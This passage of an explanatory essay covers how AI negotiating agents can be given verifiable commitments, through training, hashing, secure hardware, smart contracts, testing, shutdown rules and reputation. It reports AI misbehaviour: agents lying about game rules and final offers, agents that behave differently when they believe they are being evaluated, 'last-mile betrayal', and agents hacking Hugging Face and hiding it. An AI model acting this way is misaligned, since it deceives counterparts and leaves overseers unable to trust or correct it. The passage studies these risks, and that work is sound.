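Piche and colleagues then froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible from it. The new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to cheat the model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. But two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents.

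Two 2026 experiments suggest that training with varied partners can help give an agent a chosen degree of rigidity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents played half their games with another learning agent and half with a randomly chosen fixed strategy. They learned to cooperate with each other, but agents that trained only with other learners, or knew from the start who their partner was, learned to defect.

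Weis and colleagues explain this in three stages. First, training with varied partners teaches an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and to adapt. Second, another agent can learn to exploit this by steering the adaptive agent into cooperating while taking the larger share itself, as the always-holding buyer did with the adaptive seller. Third, when two agents that have both learned to do this train together, each steers the other towards cooperation. This last stage may not carry over to a sale. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent wants the other to cooperate, and both can cooperate at once, whereas a buyer and seller who each want the other to concede still have to agree on a price.

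In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule rather than a single strategy. It played 40% of its training games with copies of itself, 40% with ordinary learners, and 20% with partners that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. They then repeatedly trained new agents to exploit the rule and added them to its training partners. The rule had the best average score in a tournament covering five games, including Chicken, although it had access only to its own experience while playing.

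These methods mostly need repeated contact, because an agent that meets a buyer only once can't benefit from what the buyer learns. Buyers also can't shape an agent between deals once its training has ended, though it can still adapt to pressure within a conversation.

### Rigidity as an input

Instead of training a separate agent for every degree of rigidity, a company could train one agent to follow a setting that the principal chooses before each negotiation. The design below still needs to be tested, because the agents in the experiments above were trained to earn as much as possible from particular partners or to imitate preferred negotiations, not to follow such a setting.

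The trainer could give the seller's agent an artificial cost for conceding. Let m be the price that verified facts support, and k the rigidity setting. For a sale at price p, the reward is

(p − 100) − k × max(0, m − p),

and the reward for no sale is 0. The trainer draws a new k for each practice negotiation and states it in the agent's instructions. As with a surrogate goal, the agent responds to a loss that its principal does not really suffer.

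In the machine sale, m starts at 150. The verified inspection report from the previous section lowers it to 135. Complaints, threats and empty arguments do not change it. The table shows the lowest price that is still better for the agent than no sale.

| Setting k | Under pressure only | After the verified report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 117.50 |
| 3 | 137.50 | 126.25 |
| 9 | 145 | 131.50 |

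At k = 3, accepting an offer of 135 after a long complaint would give the agent a reward of 35 − 45 = −10, so it should refuse. After the report, the same offer would give a reward of 35, so the agent should accept it. Conversely, a report that raises m to 165 makes the agent less willing to sell at 150. A principal that wants its agent to ignore even true facts can freeze m at 150 and choose a large k.

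The practice buyers must also include some who bluff and some who really leave. If every buyer eventually pays 150, the agent learns to hold its price whatever the value of k, and the setting has no effect. The practice negotiations should also include false reports that look just like true ones but lack confirmation from a trusted checker. Otherwise the agent may learn to lower its price for any long document. In real use, the confirmation and the value of k must reach the agent through a channel the counterpart cannot write to.

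The designer could then repeat the pressure and information tests from the previous section at several settings, including values of k not used in training. If the price at k = 2 does not fall between the prices at 1 and 3, the agent has probably memorised a few styles instead of learning what the setting means.

### Writing a policy for one counterpart

A designer can also separate choosing a policy from carrying it out. In Lin, Zhu and colleagues' *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), each agent's strategy is a program. A language model reads the counterpart's program, writes one in reply and revises it after seeing error messages and scores. The finished program does not read the counterpart's code, so it can be completely rigid during the game even though the model wrote it for that counterpart.

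Lin and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The programs quickly found the best outcome in three simple games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In a harder game about collecting food on a grid, the results fluctuated and some programs did not run. None of these games involved dividing a surplus. In the machine sale, a model that always wrote the best reply would have the same weakness as a buyer's agent that simulates the seller's agent and then gives in to it.

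### Rules and judgment in Anthropic's constitution

Developers of general-purpose models also have to choose between rules and judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that Claude can apply the reasons to situations nobody foresaw. It keeps firm rules for a few cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as requests for help making biological weapons. According to the constitution, rules are more predictable than judgment and harder to argue around, but can work badly in unexpected situations.

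A principal can explain its priorities on delivery and quality to a negotiating agent, and set a firm rule for the highest price it can afford. A firm rule also gives a counterpart less reason to try manipulation. The constitution says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. That rules out the false final offer that Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to make. But training on such a document does not guarantee the behaviour. Of the five untrained models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared, Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest about its own price limit.

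Other parts do not carry over to bargaining. Claude's firm rules never conflict with each other, because Claude can always obey all of them by declining to act. A seller's agent can also obey a price rule by refusing to sell, but then the seller loses the deal. Two agents with firm price rules can both follow their instructions and leave their principals without a deal.

Explaining a rule to an agent can also weaken the rule. A seller may order its agent to insist on a price of 180 only because it expects the buyer to give way. Once the buyer has refused, an agent that understands this reason can see that it no longer applies, and a buyer that foresees this will refuse. The reason for not helping with a biological weapon, by contrast, holds whatever the other person does.

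## Proving a commitment and deciding who may release it

Suppose the seller has built an agent that will never sell the machine for less than 180. The buyer's agent should give way only if it believes this, and so far it has only the seller's word. It needs to know which program is running, what that program will do if the buyer refuses to pay 180, and whether the seller can replace or overrule it. The buyer might have read every line of a program that the seller then replaces, or have proof that a particular program is running without knowing how it will behave.

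### Sealing a program with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The seller can therefore commit to a program without showing it:

1. The seller adds a long random number to the program file and computes the hash.
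2. It sends the hash to the buyer before the negotiation and keeps the file secret.
3. The two agents negotiate.
4. The seller hands over the file, and the buyer checks that its hash matches.

The random number matters when the secret is easy to guess. If the seller hashed only a price, the buyer could hash every price from 100 to 200 and see which one matched.

A match proves that the seller had this file beforehand and has not altered it, but not that the seller ran it. If the program always gives the same replies to the same messages, the buyer can run it afterwards on the recorded conversation and check that the replies match. A language model usually varies its replies at random, so the seller would have to seal the source of that randomness too. Even then, the buyer discovers only after the sale that the seller ran a different program. The seller could also seal several programs and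 later reveal whichever suited it, unless it had to register a single hash in public.

A sealed program can't persuade the buyer to concede, because the buyer doesn't know what is in it. Hashes are more useful when each side should choose without seeing the other's choice, as with the sealed decisions in the boomerang protocol.

### Proving which program is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip. Even someone who controls the rest of the computer should be unable to read or alter what happens inside it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain that this hardware can also prove to outsiders which code it is running, which engineers call remote attestation. In the machine sale, it would work roughly like this:

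1. The seller shows the agent's code to the buyer, or to an auditor both sides trust, and loads it into the protected area.
2. The buyer sends a new random number, so that the seller cannot reuse an old report.
3. The chip computes a hash of the loaded code, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it or the auditor inspected.

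The hash has to cover the prompt and settings as well as the model, because the same model with a different prompt might sell at 150. Schlegel and Sun report that this kind of protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models.

The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Attackers have got around such defences, for example by timing how a chip uses its memory or by tracking which parts of memory it reads. The proof also covers only one copy of the agent. The seller might have a second agent elsewhere that would accept 150, or might negotiate directly if the buyer phones.

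Secure hardware can also prove that an agent has forgotten something, which can work like a commitment. In Schlegel and Sun's example, a rug is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to a vendor. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. As in Abreu and Gul's model, either party might be obstinate, so a flexible party pretends to be obstinate and waits for the other to give in. Its expected gain is only $2,000.

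If the buyer verifiably keeps erasing its memory of the negotiation, waiting can never make it more convinced that the vendor is obstinate, so its behaviour never changes. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which this buyer always offers $4,000 and a flexible vendor gives in. The buyer then gains $8,000 and the vendor still gains $2,000. But only the buyer can forget in this example. Two agents that both erased their memories might wait forever, and a forgetful buyer would wait forever if the vendor really was obstinate.

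Forgetting can also help a seller that meets the same customer twice. Suppose the customer wants one item a day for two days and values each at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A seller that remembers the first day charges 30, then raises the price to 60 if the customer buys. Customers who foresee this buy on the first day only if they value the item at 60 or more, and the seller earns 45 on average. If the seller provably forgets, it charges 50 on both days and earns 50 on average.

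### Letting a smart contract make the sale

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. The contract can hold money or property and release it according to its own code. The seller could use one to fix the price:

1. The seller writes a contract that gives the title to the machine to the first party that pays 180, and deposits the title in it.
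2. The buyer's agent reads the code and checks that it has no command for lowering the price or withdrawing the title.
3. The buyer's agent sends 180 to the contract.
4. The computers in the network run the code and record the result. The seller gets the money and the buyer gets the title.

The buyer now knows which program is running and that nobody can change the price. But the contract has access only to what is on the blockchain, so it cannot check whether the machine works or whether the seller has already sold it to someone else for 150 in cash.

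Another weakness, according to Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, is that block producers, the operators who put transactions in order, can see commitments before they take effect and insert their own. Suppose the contract sets a price of 150, and a pending order shows that the buyer would pay up to 180. A block producer could buy the machine first and resell it to the buyer at 180. Sun and colleagues also expect some agents to disrupt the network so that rivals' commitments do not get through, which could let an agent win a commitment race without being any faster.

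Sun and colleagues describe two ways to assure people that a program keeps to its commitment. One is a cryptographic proof that the stated program produced a result, which others can check without running the program again. In 2023, such proofs worked for networks as large as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower. The other is monitoring and penalties, which most systems in use relied on. This approach works badly when breaking a commitment occasionally brings an enormous gain, and they cite a $20 million loss from an attack that exploited this weakness.

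### Reading code and testing a model

Once the buyer knows which program is running, it still has to work out what the program will do. This is easy if the program is short:

```
if offer >= 180:
    accept
else:
    refuse
```

The code refuses every offer below 180, so anyone who reads it can see that it will refuse 179. Proof-checking software can sometimes establish the same kind of fact about longer programs. Agents that cooperate only after finding a proof also depend on such facts. A large neural network has billions of numerical settings, and no single one sets the lowest price it will accept, so in most cases the buyer can only test the network.

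A price floor is easier for the buyer to verify when code outside the model enforces it, because the buyer needs to check only that this code is running and that no sale can bypass it. This works for simple rules about prices, but a promise to respond fairly to inspection reports would still need testing.

Suppose the agent breaks its commitment with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no deviation in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

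(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a deviation, the buyer can be 95% confident that the deviation rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would pass without a deviation less than 5% of the time. A single deviation would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Sometimes far fewer trials are enough. If the buyer holds out at 120, it gains 80 if the seller's agent gives way and nothing if it doesn't. Paying 180 gains it 20 for certain, so holding out makes sense only if the agent gives way more than a quarter of the time. Eleven trials in which the agent never gives way are enough to rule that out. But if the buyer can start again after every refusal without losing anything, even a 1% failure rate gives it a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. The seller should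 therefore limit how often the same buyer can try.

The calculation doesn't apply to situations that differ from the tests. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models that kept nearly all their announcements in one game broke most of them in another. Running 30 scripts ten times each also gives less information than running 300 different conversations, because the agent may respond to a script the same way every time.

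The agent may also behave differently because the stakes are higher. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, warns of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then breaks it when the most is at stake. It also describes tests that tell an agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that it is in real use, with everything else unchanged. A difference in behaviour would be a warning sign, but an agent that passes may have used some other clue to tell tests from real deals.

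A counterpart that searches for a weak spot creates a different problem. Suppose one message in a million makes the seller's agent accept any price. There is only about a 0.03% chance that 300 random trials would include such a message. But a buyer with its own copy of the agent could try millions of messages in private, find one that works and use it in the real negotiation, where it would succeed every time. Letting the buyer test the agent thoroughly therefore gives the buyer more reason to trust it, but also makes such messages easier to find. An independent tester could reduce this risk by reporting only the results.

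### Stopping the agent without lowering the price

The seller can switch off the computer even if the agent runs on secure hardware. If the buyer refuses 180, the seller could stop the agent, start another and sell at 150. A buyer that expects this should refuse 180. Because the seller can stop its own agent, the buyer can still put pressure on the seller.

But an agent that nobody can stop will carry out its principal's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its system. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000. The company's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The fault here was accidental, but a principal that wanted an irrevocable commitment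 would design its agent to ignore changed instructions in the same way.

Some developers are moving towards models that people can always stop. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the company's own models, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). They would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, which is meant to discourage dangerous ways of completing a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after a six-week public consultation. He called for urgent action after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done.

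A model trained on such a code could still represent a committed seller, because stopping an agent need not release its principal from a commitment. Suppose the seller can halt the agent at any time but has put down a deposit of 100, which it loses if it sells to this buyer below 180 within the next two months. Like continuing to refuse, halting the agent gains the seller nothing, so the buyer has no reason to press for it. The seller can still prevent a sale it now sees as a mistake. The commitment comes from the deposit, so the model can accept shutdown as the draft code requires.

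This does not help if the mistake was the price itself. If the buyer can pay at most 170, the seller can stop the agent but cannot save the sale without losing its deposit. A principal that wants to correct such errors needs someone who can change the commitment.

### Choosing who can release the commitment

Each way of allowing a release corrects some mistakes and gives the counterpart something to exploit.

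| Who can release the seller | What the buyer might try | Which mistakes it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| The seller, at any time | Refusing until the seller gives in | Any that the seller notices |
| A third party | Bribing or misleading the third party | Those the third party accepts as genuine |
| The seller, after a delay | Waiting | Those that can wait |
| Anyone who proves a stated condition | Faking the condition | Those the seller foresaw |
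| Nobody | Nothing | None |

A third party who can release a commitment should gain nothing from the sale, because otherwise the counterpart can pay for a release, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer's bet. Sun and colleagues illustrate how tempting a bribe can be, using the example of two drivers at a crossing who follow a mediator's signals. Each driver's payoff averages 4.3 when the mediator draws the signals fairly. A driver would get 7 every time if the mediator always let it go first at full speed, so it could pay the mediator 2 per crossing and still come out ahead. No single signal would prove that the mediator had cheated, because the signals are supposed to be random.

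A delay works only if it costs the counterpart enough. Suppose the seller must give notice before lowering its price to 150, and each day of waiting shrinks the buyer's gain by 5%. The buyer gains 20 by paying 180 now, or 50 minus the loss from delay by waiting. Paying now is better for the buyer only if the notice period is at least 18 days. A buyer that needs the machine tomorrow would pay 180 even if the notice period were much shorter.

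Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period after the agents agree, during which the principal can review the deal before it becomes final. The company that bought servers could then have cancelled. Cancelling ends the deal instead of improving its terms, so this right does not make the seller's price easier to bargain down. But a seller that has agreed to 150 could cancel because another buyer offers 170. To prevent this, the parties could allow cancellation only for stated reasons, or set a cancellation fee of more than 20.

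Stated conditions need evidence that neither party can fake. The seller might allow its agent to go down to 135 if a named inspector confirms that the machine needs a new part costing 30. A condition such as "if the price turns out to be unreasonable" would be much less useful, because the buyer could claim this at any time. Even a clear rule fails if its input is false. In the crossing example, a car owner could leave the driving program unchanged but alter the car so that it misreads a signal to go cautiously as a signal to go fast.

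A principal can combine these methods. The seller could let the inspector's report lower the price, require 18 days' notice for any other reduction, and keep the right to halt its agent at any time. The buyer would have to check all three rules, so each additional way out makes the commitment harder to explain and verify.

### Contracts, penalties and reputation

A buyer that cannot inspect the agent can still consider what the seller would lose by breaking its word. A legal contract binds the seller no matter which program it runs or who overrules that program. This is a great advantage when the agent is a large neural network. But Schlegel and Sun note that contracts never cover every case and are costly to enforce. Reid and colleagues add that nobody can punish an AI agent as they would an employee, so each agent needs an identifiable person or organisation to answer for it.

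Like the seller's deposit, a penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the commitment, and it has to be even larger if the seller might escape it. For example, a seller that has promised the machine at 150 gains 20 by selling it to someone else at 170. If the first buyer can prove the breach and collect the penalty only half the time, the penalty must be more than 40.

A penalty that is large enough today may be too small later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise backed by a penalty might fail because powerful AI could make breaking it far more profitable, or because new leaders might want different things. The seller's deposit has similar weaknesses. If a shortage pushes another buyer's offer to 350, the seller gains 200 by breaking its promise to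 sell at 150, and a deposit of 100 would not stop it.

Patell and Guest distinguish such penalties from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the unwanted action difficult or impossible. If the seller hands the machine to an independent warehouse that will release it only to the first buyer, a higher offer matters less, though the warehouse must also resist bribes.

Reputation can take the place of a deposit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a good reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral, even when dealing with someone only once. Suppose a reputation for firm prices lets the seller get 180 instead of 150 in each later sale. Giving in to a stubborn buyer now would gain it 50, but cost it 30 in each later sale if other buyers found out. If the seller values later gains as much as present ones, two such sales are enough reason to hold firm, though a seller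 about to close its business has no such reason.

Buyers also need to know whose reputation they are looking at. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one principal can create many agents that endorse each other. Researchers cited by Reid and colleagues found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Tying each agent to a verified principal would let a reputation system count endorsements from all of a principal's agents as one.

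### Shared marketplaces and unknown counterparts

How much of this a counterpart can check depends on where the agents negotiate. If one company controls all the agents, it can inspect them. In a shared marketplace, the operator could require agents to run on secure hardware and could keep a record of their commitments. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the record of its own agent's actions. The signature proves that the participant stands by the record, but the record could still be false.

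The framework also recommends that a marketplace define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment", because two companies' agents may use the same word differently. Before a deal becomes binding, both agents would confirm its terms in a fixed format. Shared definitions matter for commitments too. If the seller's "final price" excludes delivery but the buyer thinks it includes delivery, each may believe that the other has broken its word. The framework lists these controls as options and does not measure how well they work.

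On the open internet, agents may meet counterparts that no operator vouches for. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterpart as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems, and limiting how much an agent can stake on any one deal. The buyer of the machine could follow this advice by paying a small deposit first and the rest only after its own inspector has seen the machine running.
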